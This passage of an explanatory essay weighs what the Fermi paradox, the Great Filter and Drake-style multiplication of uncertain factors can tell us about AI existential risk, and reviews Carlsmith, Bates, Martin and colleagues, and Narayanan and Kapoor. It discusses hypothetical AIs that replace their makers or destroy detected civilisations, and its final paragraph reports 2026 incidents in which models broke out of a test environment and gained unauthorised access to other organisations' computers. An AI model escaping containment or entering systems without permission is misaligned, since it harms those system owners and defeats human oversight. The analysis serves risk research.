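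That rise depends partly on which outcomes are on the list. The makers might survive and live quietly on their own planet. If we move 0.1 of the prior from the last row to this outcome, the probability of the three bad outcomes rises only from 50% to 66%, and the new outcome has a one in three chance.

The silence also provides no evidence about whether engineers can align AI, that is, get it to pursue the goals they intend. Before taking the silence into account, the odds of hostile expansion against friendly expansion were 3 to 5. The silence has a likelihood of 0.01 under either kind of expansion, so the odds remain 3 to 5. They would change only if one kind were harder to see than the other. For example, if friendly expansion were twice as likely to escape notice, the odds would become 3 to 10.

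### How an early filter weakens the argument

The calculation assumed that many civilisations have reached our stage. If the early steps are so improbable that almost none have, we should expect an empty sky whatever AI usually does, so the likelihood is close to 1 in every row. The next table shows the posteriors for different prior probabilities of such an early filter, assuming the filter is independent of what AI does.

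| Prior chance of an early filter | AI replaces makers and expands | Both destroyed | AI stays quiet | Makers survive and expand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 48% | 48% | 2% |
| 50% | 25% | 17% | 17% | 42% |
| 90% | 29% | 11% | 11% | 49% |
| 100% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 50% |

Even a 50% prior probability of an early filter removes most of the reassurance about hostile expansion, because an early filter can explain the silence even if AI does tend to expand. Observing the silence raises the probability of an early filter from 50% to 83%.

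The same figures show Lewis's conflict between the two beliefs. Someone might be certain that civilisations at our stage expand, whether under their own control or an AI's, and think there is a 50% chance of an early filter. For this person, the silence raises the probability of an early filter from 50% to 99% but does not make a hostile AI any less likely.

Miller (2018) argues in *When two existential risks are better than one* that this conflict makes a late filter and an unfriendly AI anti-correlated risks, so strong evidence for both may be less alarming than strong evidence for only one. Miller uses Bayesian models in which we know that at most one of the two risks is real but have evidence for both.

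An invented example shows how this can work. Suppose each of two perils has a 10% chance of being real, and there is an 80% chance that neither is. There is a 90% chance that our methods of detecting danger are sound, meaning that they warn of a peril if and only if it is real. If they are unsound, each warning has a 50% chance of occurring, whether or not the peril is real. After a warning about only one peril, the chance that we are safe falls to 17%. Warnings about both can occur only if the methods are unsound, so they are not evidence of danger, and the chance that we are safe returns to 80%. This result depends on the two perils being mutually exclusive. A filter that destroys civilisations before they build AI rules out an AI that expands, but an AI that stays quiet could itself be the late filter.

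### Disasters that leave no machines behind

One reply to the objection is that the disaster might destroy the AI too, as in the nuclear war Garrett describes. An AI could help cause such a war, or a pandemic, long before it could run an economy without people. AI could therefore contribute to the dangers Hanson left on the list, even though Hanson removed powerful hostile AI from it.

To be a filter, a disaster of this kind has to do more than kill one species. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson points out that the Earth should remain habitable for about another 1.5 billion years. Even if nearly all multicellular life died, the simpler survivors would keep complex cells and sexual reproduction, so intelligent life might evolve again and the disaster would only delay expansion. If ten intelligent species arose on a planet in turn, each with an even chance of destroying itself, the chance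 that at least one would survive is 99.9%. Self-destruction would have to be almost certain each time to keep the planet silent. Hanson's argument assumes that intelligence evolves again fairly readily, which is less certain than the survival of simple life. But it suggests that a war could kill all humans and machines and still explain little of the silence.

Dougan also describes machines that disappear with their makers, but attributes the extinction to depopulation rather than AI. In this account, machines take over more of the work as the population shrinks. Once the last people die, the machines stop because nobody needs them. Dougan argues that machines will remain tools and never become conscious, because conscious machines would have colonised the universe and we would see them.

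This inference assumes that civilisations are common. If almost none ever arose, we would see no colonising machines even if machines readily became conscious. Colonisation also seems possible without consciousness. A self-replicating probe has to navigate, mine, manufacture and repair itself, and none of these tasks obviously requires it to have experiences. If its makers launched it before they died out, it could keep following its instructions. Dougan's account would explain the silence if machines always needed people to keep them running, but machines that dependent would also be unlikely to take over.

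### Why a surviving AI might stay at home

An AI that replaced its makers and never left its planet would fit the silence better, since it would be there to stop any later species from expanding. A reader of Armstrong's post suggested that such an AI might stay because people who build AI will usually give it goals concerning their own planet, either for safety or because they want it for a local task. An accident with such a system could kill everyone without giving it goals that involve other stars.

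Another reader answered that energy is useful for nearly any goal and that most of it lies outside the AI's own solar system. But an AI with local goals would have to wait years for anything from even the nearest star, and its own sun might already supply more energy than it could use. Local goals are therefore a plausible reason not to colonise the Galaxy for its resources, but a weaker reason not to send probes to look for threats.

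In Hanson's second type of filter, a world government might forbid expansion for fear that distant colonies would escape its control and become more powerful than the home planet. Hanson considers this unlikely, but not clearly less likely than a disaster that kills all life. An AI could have the same fear about copies of itself, because they would be out of reach for years at a time and their goals might change. It could also enforce a ban for much longer than a human government could.

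The astrophysicist Sergey Popov proposed a gentler version in May 2026. As Ivliev reports, Popov expects civilisations to become too complex for their members to manage, and therefore to leave more and more big decisions to AI. Much of the appeal of settling the Galaxy comes from romance and prestige, and a rational AI might see no point in it. In this account, the AI's makers could live comfortably while following its advice, so even if Popov is right, the silence would not be a warning about AI.

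To explain the silence, each of these accounts must apply to nearly every civilisation. If a thousand civilisations built AI and each system independently had a 99% chance of staying at home, ten would still expand on average, and the chance that none did would be only about 1 in 23,000. Civilisations differ in their histories, and their AI systems would presumably have different goals. Rationality alone would not make the systems act alike, because the rational choice depends on a system's goals.

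### Ivliev's case for quiet expansion

Ivliev makes this last point against Popov. Even an AI with no taste for empire might want backups of its knowledge, of its makers' biology or of itself in case a disaster struck its home system. Ivliev expresses the choice as an inequality:

pV > c

Here p is the chance, per billion years, of a disaster that would end a civilisation confined to one place, V is the value the civilisation places on surviving, and c is the amount of resources the backups would need. If c is small enough, even a modest chance of disaster justifies sending them. The inequality assumes that the backups would work and that survival and resources can be measured in the same units. An AI that cared only about finishing a local task might place very little value on its long-term survival, so the inequality doesn't show that every AI would expand.

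The estimate of the cost is the most useful part of the argument. Ivliev considers a 10 kg probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is

½ × 10 kg × (3 × 10⁶ m/s)² = 4.5 × 10¹³ joules

or 12.5 gigawatt-hours. That is roughly the energy of the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre of space near the Earth in nine hours. The real cost would be higher, because no launch system is perfectly efficient and the probe also has to slow down. At this speed it would take 10,000 years to travel 100 light years and about 10⁷ years to cross the Galaxy, which is roughly a thousandth of the Galaxy's age. A civilisation could send one probe to each of the 10,000 or so target systems within 100 light years by launching one a year for 10,000 years. If each probe that arrived built only two or three others, there could be between a million and a billion outposts within a few million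 years.

Such probes might be very hard to notice because they could be small, use little energy and spend long periods switched off. Infrared surveys have found no obvious cases of galaxies full of industrial waste heat, but this is only weak evidence against the presence of 10 kg machines. In *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, a news article on Ivliev's work, Tomaswick (2026) takes the work to mean that successful civilisations may exist in a quiet state.

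But Ivliev thinks no old civilisation capable of expansion arose near enough to reach us, because even quiet expansion should have brought something to the Solar System by now. The filter would then come before AI-run space industry, which Ivliev guesses humanity might reach in 50 to 200 years. This supports the original objection, because it implies that an AI that outlived its makers would probably expand.

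But the two halves of Ivliev's argument are in tension, because the harder the probes are to see, the less we learn from not having seen them. In the four-outcome example, if expansion is usually quiet enough to raise the likelihood of the silence from 0.01 to 0.9, the probability of hostile expansion falls only from 30% to 29%.

A search of the Solar System could strengthen the evidence. Ellery argues that the Moon would be a good place for a visiting probe to make copies of itself. The probe could build nuclear reactors from lunar materials, and these would leave unusual ratios of thorium to isotopes of neodymium or barium. Traces of mining on asteroids would be harder to tell from natural processes. If careful surveys found no such traces, quiet expansion would become less likely, though a survey of the Moon could not rule out probes that had never landed there.

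### Expansion too fast to see coming

Machines might also escape notice by travelling almost as fast as light. Readers of Lewis's forum post discussed a wave of probes moving at 99.9% of the speed of light. If it started 100,000 light years away, it would reach us only 100 years after the light from its departure. A wave moving at half the speed of light would give us 100,000 years to see it coming. A young civilisation could therefore expect to see an empty sky until shortly before the probes arrived, even if expanding AI systems were common.

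Another reader replied that this only replaces the puzzle of the empty sky with the puzzle of why nobody has taken our planet. Such probes would cross the Galaxy in about 100,000 years, and many of its planets are billions of years older than ours. If expanding AI systems were common, they should have occupied the Earth long before humans evolved, and most young civilisations should have arisen much earlier than ours did. The first reader could answer that nobody can evolve on a planet that machines have already taken apart. Carter raised the same difficulty about the origin of life. It makes an unoccupied Earth weaker evidence that such systems are rare than it first appears, but it does not explain why we arrived so late.

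### A hostile AI from another planet

Unlike the other replies, Bailey's suggestion that an alien AI destroys every civilisation it detects does not require nearly every civilisation to make the same fatal mistake. A single AI, built long ago, could silence the whole Galaxy if it spread widely and remained hidden. Hanson left hostile aliens on the list of possible late filters and urged people to stop broadcasting to them.

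Humanity's survival so far is only weak evidence against such an AI. People have been making strong radio broadcasts for about a century. An AI more than 50 light years away could not yet have received the first of them and sent anything back, even at the speed of light. By Ivliev's count, only about a thousand target systems are close enough for a response to have arrived. An AI with a probe in every system would have had time to act, but it might be waiting for something more threatening than radio. One of Lewis's readers imagined machines buried in every planet that attack only when a civilisation becomes able to remake the Galaxy.

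We can adjust this hypothesis to fit almost anything we observe, so the silence does not favour it over an early filter, which predicts an empty sky equally well without needing a hidden power to enforce it. The hypothesis would also give little support to Bailey's proposed moratorium on AI research, because a civilisation that gave up AI but kept broadcasting would still attract the attacker and might be less able to defend itself.

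## The case for borrowing the Drake equation's treatment of uncertainty

Bailey, Garrett and their critics all try to learn something about AI from our failure to detect alien civilizations. Other writers borrow only the arithmetic of the Drake equation, which, like many estimates of AI risk, multiplies several factors that nobody can measure. In 2018, three researchers at Oxford argued that people had been calculating the equation's result in a misleading way, and others soon tried their method on AI risk.

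### Ranges instead of single guesses

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) begins with a toy example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star has a civilisation. We know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. The usual practice is to use the middle value, 0.1, for each factor. The product is then one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

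They then had a computer pick a random value for each factor from its range, multiply the nine values together, and repeat this many times, with each result representing one galaxy. This time, 21.45% of the galaxies were empty. The average number of civilisations was still 100, but a minority of galaxies with very many civilisations accounted for most of that average, and half had fewer than about nine. A few very small factors are enough to empty a galaxy, and using 0.1 for every factor rules out that possibility.

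"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" applies this to the real Drake equation, which estimates N, the expected number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy. The paper first recombines published estimates of each factor at random, then repeats the analysis with its own ranges, chosen to reflect what scientists know.

| Source of the ranges | Mean N | Median N | Chance that N is below 1 | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
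|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimates | 53 million | 100 | 30% | 10% |
| The authors' own ranges | 27 million | 0.32 | 52% | 38% |

The second row depends mostly on the origin of life. The authors write the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins as

f_l = 1 − e^(−λVt)

where λ is the rate at which life starts per unit of volume and time, V is the volume of suitable material and t is the time available. They think our ignorance of λVt covers at least 200 orders of magnitude. They therefore drew its logarithm from a bell curve centred on one origin of life per planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. About 42% of such draws give less than one origin per ten billion planets. The other ranges are much narrower, for example 0.001 to 1 for the fraction of living planets that produce intelligence.

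Even with the most optimistic published value for every other factor, the chance that N is below 1 is 41%. But when Chrisman, a co-author of one of the AI models described below, reran the calculation assuming that life begins on every suitable planet, the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy fell to 10%.

Sandberg and colleagues also calculated how much the absence of any sign of alien civilisations should change these estimates. It raises the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy from 52% to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on the observation used. A search of 1,000 nearby stars that finds nothing barely changes the figure, while the absence of any settlement in our part of the Galaxy changes it a great deal. Nearly all of the adjustment is to f_l, the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins. Its median drops by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median of L, the lifetime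 of civilisations, drops by a factor of about two at most. They conclude that the lack of alien signals is only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct.

This agrees with the budget for the Great Filter and counts against Garrett's argument, which relied on a single optimistic value for the biological factors. By the paper's own account, its conclusion would change if scientists narrowed the range for the past steps to less than about seven orders of magnitude.

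### Carlsmith's chain of conditions

Estimates of AI risk can be broken into factors, as in the Drake equation. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, sets out six conditions that would together amount to a catastrophe by 2070, and gives the probability of each if the earlier ones hold.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over humans.
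2. There are strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause great damage, say more than $1 trillion.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. This loss destroys humanity's long-term potential, which is what Carlsmith means by an existential catastrophe.

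Carlsmith gave each condition a rough probability, multiplied the probabilities to get about 5%, and in May 2022 raised the estimate to more than 10%. Both figures, like the older estimates of N, come from multiplying single guesses.

In the 2022 essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates replaced the single guesses with a survey. Forty-two people from online communities concerned with AI risk answered, and 14 of them considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions assumed that someone had already invented artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas, so Bates left out Carlsmith's first condition. Bates also added a condition to exclude cases in which people deliberately use the AI to cause a catastrophe.

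| Condition, given the ones above it | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
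| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |

Bates then used the first of the two astronomical methods. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six questions, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or more. Bates summarised them as 1.6%, less than a tenth of the 18.7% in the table.

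This happens because a high answer can't offset a low one when probabilities are multiplied. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% have a product of about 1%, and even an answer of 100% to the sixth question leaves it there. One low answer is therefore enough to make the product low, and with six questions there are six chances to draw one.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023) builds an interactive model from Carlsmith's six conditions. For each condition, it fits a curve to the estimates of AI safety researchers whom Open Philanthropy had asked to review Carlsmith's report. Multiplying each reviewer's own estimates together gives a median of 9.15% across reviewers. When the model instead drew a probability for each condition separately from its curve, half of the products were below 1% and about a tenth were above 15%. Another run started from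 Carlsmith's own estimates, whose product is 5%, and widened the range around each one. The median fell to about 0.75%.

### How the average and the typical case come apart

To illustrate these figures with a smaller example, suppose a catastrophe requires four conditions. Each has a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9. We think the two values are equally likely, and learning one condition's probability would tell us nothing about the others. This gives 16 equally likely combinations of probabilities.

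| Factors equal to 0.9 | Combinations | Risk of catastrophe | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% | less than 0.001% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.81% | 0.30% |
| 3 | 4 | 7.29% | 1.82% |
| 4 | 1 | 65.61% | 4.10% |

The contributions add up to 6.25%, which is the mean risk. Using the middle value of 0.5 for each factor gives the same result, since 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. The median is 0.81%, and the risk is below 1% in 11 of the 16 combinations. The mean is much higher because about two-thirds of it comes from the one combination in which all four factors are high.

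The overall probability of a catastrophe is 6.25%. We have a one in 16 chance of facing a risk of 66%, a one in four chance of facing a risk of 7.3%, and so on, and the overall probability is the sum of these risks, each weighted by its chance. The median is low, but it describes the most common sort of world, and we don't know that we live in one.

Martin and colleagues give the general rule for two uncertain factors x and y:

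E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

E stands for the mean. The last term is the covariance, which is positive if x tends to be high when y is high, and zero if the two are independent. So for independent factors, the mean of the product is the product of the means, however wide the ranges are. In their model, the mean fell very slightly as they widened the ranges, but only because they had held each factor's median fixed instead of its mean.

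### Why the spread matters more for aliens

Spread made a large difference to the Fermi paradox, even though it leaves the mean alone, because that question concerns a different feature of the distribution than AI risk does, as Martin and colleagues explain. Sandberg and colleagues wanted to know how likely it is that N is below one. This probability depends on how much of the distribution lies in its lower tail, and wider ranges put more of it there. The chance of an AI catastrophe is itself a mean, so a fatter lower tail makes no difference if the upper tail compensates.

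We can show both effects with the four factors above. Let their product p now be the chance that a suitable planet produces a civilisation, and take a small galaxy with 100 such planets. The chance that all of them are empty is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. If we fix p at its mean of 0.0625, this is about 0.16%. If we instead average the chance over the 16 combinations, we get 46%. The same p applies to every planet, so if it is low, they all tend to be empty.

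With only one planet, the chance that it is empty is 1 − p, which averages 93.75% whether or not we fix p in advance. Humanity's future is like that single planet. Bates argued that AI risk resembles the Fermi paradox because both involve multiplying uncertain conditional probabilities and both have one outcome that differs enormously from all the others. Those similarities aren't enough, because the astronomical case also involves billions of planets that share the same unknown factors.

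### Which average to use

Bates obtained the 1.6% by taking the geometric mean of the odds. To find the geometric mean of n numbers, you multiply them together and take the nth root, which gives very small numbers much more influence than an ordinary average does. The ordinary average of the same 5,000 products is much higher, at 9.65%.

It also explains most of the apparent fall in risk. The percentages in the survey table are geometric means of the odds for each question, and multiplying them gives 18.7%. Multiplying each respondent's answers first and then taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.6%. With ordinary averages, the order makes almost no difference, since averaging first gives 9.74% and multiplying first gives 9.65%. The 1.6% figure is sensitive to a few unusual respondents, and leaving out extreme answers raised it to about 7%.

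There is a respectable case for using geometric averaging to pool several forecasters' opinions on the same question. But Bates describes the 5,000 products as worlds that we might live in, so the 1.6% can't be the overall risk. About 5% of those worlds have a risk of at least 50%, and they alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk.

Each product combines one person's view of alignment with another's view of whether we could contain a hostile system, so the products are neither worlds nor anyone's forecasts. Bates concedes that readers could dispute the choice of average and considers the spread more important than the 1.6%. But the essay's conclusion that the actual risk is almost an order of magnitude lower than most experts think depends on that choice.

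### When the factors rise and fall together

So far the factors have been independent. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, uses a chain that shows why this matters. The paper describes four ways in which humanity might survive: scientific obstacles prevent very powerful AI, governments ban it, its goals lead it to spare us, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. If each has a 10% chance of working once the previous ones have failed, the risk is 66%. At 50% the risk is 6.25%, and at 90% it is 0.01%.

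Now suppose you can't decide between the pessimist who says 10% and the optimist who says 90%, but you think one of them is right about all four. Your risk is then the average of 66% and 0.01%, or about 33%. In the worked example, each factor was also equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, but the factors were independent and the risk was 6.25%. Linking the factors makes the risk about five times as high. If they instead balanced out, so that two were always high and two were always low, the risk would be 0.81%.

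For AI, a positive link seems more plausible. If AI systems turn out to be much more capable than expected, for example, it may be harder both to control their goals and to stop them once they misbehave. Making each probability conditional on the earlier steps accounts for how one event affects the next, but someone who underestimates the danger at one step may still underestimate it at the others. The reviewers' answers may show this. Multiplying each reviewer's own answers together gave a median of 9.15%, but the median fell below 1% when the model drew each answer separately. Part of the gap could come from the shape of the fitted curves, but independent draws would also break up any consistently pessimistic set of answers.

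Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle" when factors are linked, but suspects that a better statistician could repair it. Martin and colleagues say that their model leaves out covariances that are probably not zero. Linked factors could also affect the astronomical calculation. Sandberg and colleagues tested two possible links, life spreading from planet to planet and gamma-ray bursts sterilising whole regions, and found that the effect was modest.

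### What the chain leaves out

A chain of conditions covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith points out that AI could also cause an existential catastrophe in other ways. If a second, independent route had the same 6.25% risk as the one in the worked example, the total would be 1 − 0.9375², or about 12%. Participants in a workshop on the 2023 model raised cases that fit the chain badly, such as a system that gains power entirely legally, or a catastrophe that results from rapid social change without any AI seeking power.

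Wider ranges make the typical world look safer if catastrophe needs a long list of conditions, but more dangerous if survival does. Suppose humanity survives only if four things go right, and each has a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, as before. The mean chance of survival is then 6.25%, but the median is 0.81%, so in most possible worlds we are almost certainly doomed. Chrisman noticed this reversal in a post that treated catastrophe as inevitable unless something prevented it.

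The choice between the two pictures depends on what one believes about AI. Martin and colleagues cite the AI safety researcher Nate Soares for the view that survival is the outcome that requires many conditions to be met, because many groups are building AI and any one of them could cause the catastrophe. On the other side, humanity has often survived earlier dangers without meeting a fixed list of conditions. Martin and colleagues recommend treating the structure as uncertain, as well as the numbers. In the worked example, someone who gave the two pictures equal weight would put the risk at 50%, so the choice of structure can matter far more than the ranges.

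Bates considered the structural objection that a modeller could make the risk as small as they liked by adding more doubtful conditions. Shortening the chain to four conditions produced fewer worlds with extremely low risk but left the geometric mean much the same. This test merged steps within one route to catastrophe and didn't add other routes.

Bates also acknowledges that the chain assumes only one AGI is ever built. If people build many, spread can lower the risk. Suppose ten systems each have the same unknown chance p of causing a catastrophe, with p taken from the worked example, and we survive only if none of them does. With p fixed at 6.25%, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 48%. With the full spread, it is 23%, because p is usually low enough that all ten systems are fairly safe. The same effect made an empty galaxy more likely in the example with 100 planets. Building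 ten systems is still much more dangerous than building one.

### Using the spread to decide what to investigate

Bates makes better use of the distribution in advising funders. A risk below 1% and a risk of 66% call for different policies, so finding out which we face would be valuable. In the worked example, learning that one factor is 0.1 would lower the estimate from 6.25% to 1.25%, and learning that it is 0.9 would raise it to 11.25%. In the survey, the most useful thing to learn about an AI that had escaped control was whether humans could still contain it. Experts and non-experts also differed most on that question.

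This advice needs more than a range of opinions. Suppose half of the experts think containment will almost certainly fail and half think it will almost certainly work. The survey would produce the same distribution whatever the reason for their disagreement. They may disagree about a fact that nobody can change, such as how hard the problem is, in which case research could show which policy we need. Or they may disagree about how careful the companies that build AI will be, in which case governments could improve the odds directly.

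## The case that these methods cannot yield a usable probability

A chain of conditions requires a probability for each condition, and the Great Filter requires one for each of its steps. Sceptics argue that nobody has good grounds for choosing these probabilities, and that governments should therefore not rely on the results.

### Choosing a reference class

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) identifies kinds of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble and estimates how often each kind leads to extinction or serious failure. The estimated chance of human extinction from AI by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how these events are chosen and combined. The table gives the fifty-year estimates.

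| Reference class | What the figures measure | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | Share of other species that die out because of it | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 1 in 5 billion | 58.5% | 2.3% |
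| AI systems so far | Chance of an incident that kills 8 billion people | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction | Chance that one causes it | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

The highest average is about 1,200 times the lowest, and the estimates also vary widely within a class. Bailey's second species argument belongs in the first row, where the highest figure is the roughly 67% of genera of very large animals that died out soon after humans arrived. Other great apes are also clever, but Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that they caused. Averaging over the four genera of great apes lowers the figure to 17%, and averaging over all 72 genera of primates lowers it to 0.9%. Invasive species give even lower figures. Each predatory mammal that people introduce to an island raises a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced plant-eating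 mammals do not raise it. No observation can show which of these animals a superintelligence would most resemble.

The answer also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Freitas-Groff got a range of 5% to 60% when estimating the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control, instead of the chance of extinction.

Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering the other's example with one of its own. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison someone must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. Most of the classes, for example, don't support a probability of doom above 50%. This is a fair defence of using the exercise to locate disagreements, but a weaker defence of the averages, which depend on weights that Freitas-Groff chose partly by intuition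 and invites readers to change.

### When there is too little data to correct the prior

The estimate from threatening inventions shows how a number can emerge from a record that contains no catastrophes. We can describe a prior as an imaginary record of *a* catastrophes and *b* safe cases. If *n* real cases then pass without a catastrophe, the estimated chance that the next case will be one is

a / (a + b + n)

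Freitas-Groff used a prior equivalent to having seen half a catastrophe and half a safe case. With this prior, if seven threatening inventions have not caused extinction, the chance that the next one will is about 6%. If 81 have not, it is 0.6%. These figures are close to the ends of the range in the table, so much of that range could come from how finely one divides the history of technology.

The choice of *a* and *b* matters even more. The next table uses invented numbers to compare three priors after a short record with no catastrophes and after a long record with many.

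| Imaginary catastrophes and safe cases | Estimate after 10 real cases and no catastrophe | Estimate after 10,000 real cases and 100 catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 8.3% | 1.01% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 4.5% | 1.00% |
| 0.01 and 1 | 0.09% | 1.00% |

The last column shows a motor insurer's situation, where people who began with very different opinions end up agreeing. Anyone estimating the chance of extinction from AI is in the situation shown in the middle column, where everyone has seen the same record but the highest estimate is still about 90 times the lowest.

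Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, found this problem throughout the study of existential risk. They reviewed 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard and rated the methods behind them on rigour, treatment of uncertainty, usefulness and ease of use. They grouped the Great Filter with other purely analytical arguments, which they rated "Very Low" on everything except ease of use. They could trace only one estimate based on the Great Filter, in an unpublished 2006 working paper that is no longer online. They still think such arguments can help people choose a prior, because the prior matters so much when evidence is scarce. But a prior taken from the Great Filter depends on an earlier prior about the past steps.

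Having some data may not be enough to remove the disagreement. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic. Each was the chance of a laboratory infection multiplied by the chance that it would spread, yet the two differed by a factor of more than ten million.

### A risk that depends on our decisions

The chance that life begins on a suitable planet depends on chemistry and geology, and astrobiologists' estimates don't change it. The risk from AI depends partly on what developers and governments do, which depends in turn on how dangerous they think AI is.

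Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if governments do nothing and 2% if they impose strict controls, and that they are equally likely to do either. The overall probability is 11%, but a government deciding whether to impose controls needs to compare the 20% with the 2%. If governments imposed controls in response to the 11% estimate, the risk would be 2% and the estimate would have been too high.

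Beard and colleagues deal with this by assuming that people will continue to reduce each risk about as much as they do now. That assumption is easier to apply to asteroids, since we can calculate where one will go if nobody tries to deflect it. "Doing nothing" is harder to define for AI, because companies have to make their systems somewhat controllable to sell them.

The silence from other civilisations is little help in judging how much difference precautions make, because at best it reflects an average over civilisations that took precautions and civilisations that did not. The exception would be a filter so severe that almost no civilisation survived, whatever it did.

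### The patient's scan

A further objection is that we know far more about our own AI systems than about any other civilisation's, so an average across civilisations may tell us little about our own risk. Suppose 1% of people of a patient's age have a certain tumour. Before any tests, 1% is the doctor's best estimate for the patient. A scan then gives a result that is 10,000 times as likely if the patient has the tumour as if not, which raises the chance of a tumour to 99%. If the rate in the population had been only 0.1%, the chance would still be 91%, so the population average now makes little difference to the doctor's estimate.

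Engineers can examine AI systems in a similar way, by reading the records of what a system did, changing its training and running the same test thousands of times. If the silence is evidence about AI at all, it is evidence about the average fate of civilisations that nobody has observed, whose AI may work quite differently from ours. That evidence is also much worse than the doctor's 1%, which came from counting patients.

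The strength of this objection depends on how clear the scan is. If a blurred scan gave a result that was only three times as likely with a tumour as without one, a population rate of 1% would imply about a 3% chance of a tumour, and a rate of 0.1% would imply about a 0.3% chance, so the population rate would matter as much as before. Engineers have a fairly clear picture of some present systems, but no superintelligence exists for them to examine. A reliable average over other civilisations would therefore still be valuable, but the silence does not provide one.

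### What to do without a reliable number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A forecast can therefore justify such a restriction only if it is based on past cases, a reliable theory or the forecaster's record of successful forecasts. AI risk has no suitable past cases, and the available theories rest on weak assumptions, for example that an AI as capable as a person would need about as much computation as a human brain.

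A good record of forecasting elections and wars can show that someone is good at predicting ordinary events, but not that they can distinguish a small risk from a tiny one. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet we would need about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, for a 95% chance that the better forecaster scores higher.

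Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the published estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the groups that produce forecasts. In addition, one popular scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

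They fear that a government that accepted even a 1% estimate would multiply it by billions of lives and conclude that it should halt AI development. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, and policymaking that responds faster to new evidence. They see a use for forecasts of AI's performance and economic effects, which people can check, but oppose restrictions on AI development.

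The last recommendation goes further than their argument supports. Their claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk is itself a judgement about the probability of an unprecedented event. They can still rely on their principle that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit freedom, but that principle concerns who must justify a policy, and the risk could be large even if nobody can prove it. A policy that would be worthwhile if the risk were negligible might be inadequate if it were 20%.

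Beard and colleagues find similar problems but argue that people who must choose which dangers to work on can't avoid comparing probabilities, so researchers should produce them more carefully. Every source on AI in their review relied on opinion, often gathered in a simple survey. They recommend structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates and reasons anonymously, read a summary of the others' answers and revise their own over several rounds. In a newer method, participants discuss their differences openly but submit their final estimates in private.

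The 2022 tournament tested roughly this approach, and the experts still disagreed afterward. Beard and colleagues would not necessarily count that as a failure. They note that structured methods can measure uncertainty without removing it, and regard a wide range as more honest than the confident single figures common in the field. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that even an honest range from 0.25% to 12% does not justify a costly government policy.

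### The direct evidence by December 2026

By December 2026, researchers had much better evidence about how AI systems behave than Bailey had in 2023. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which also records this event and describes three incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' computer systems without permission. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a detailed assessment.

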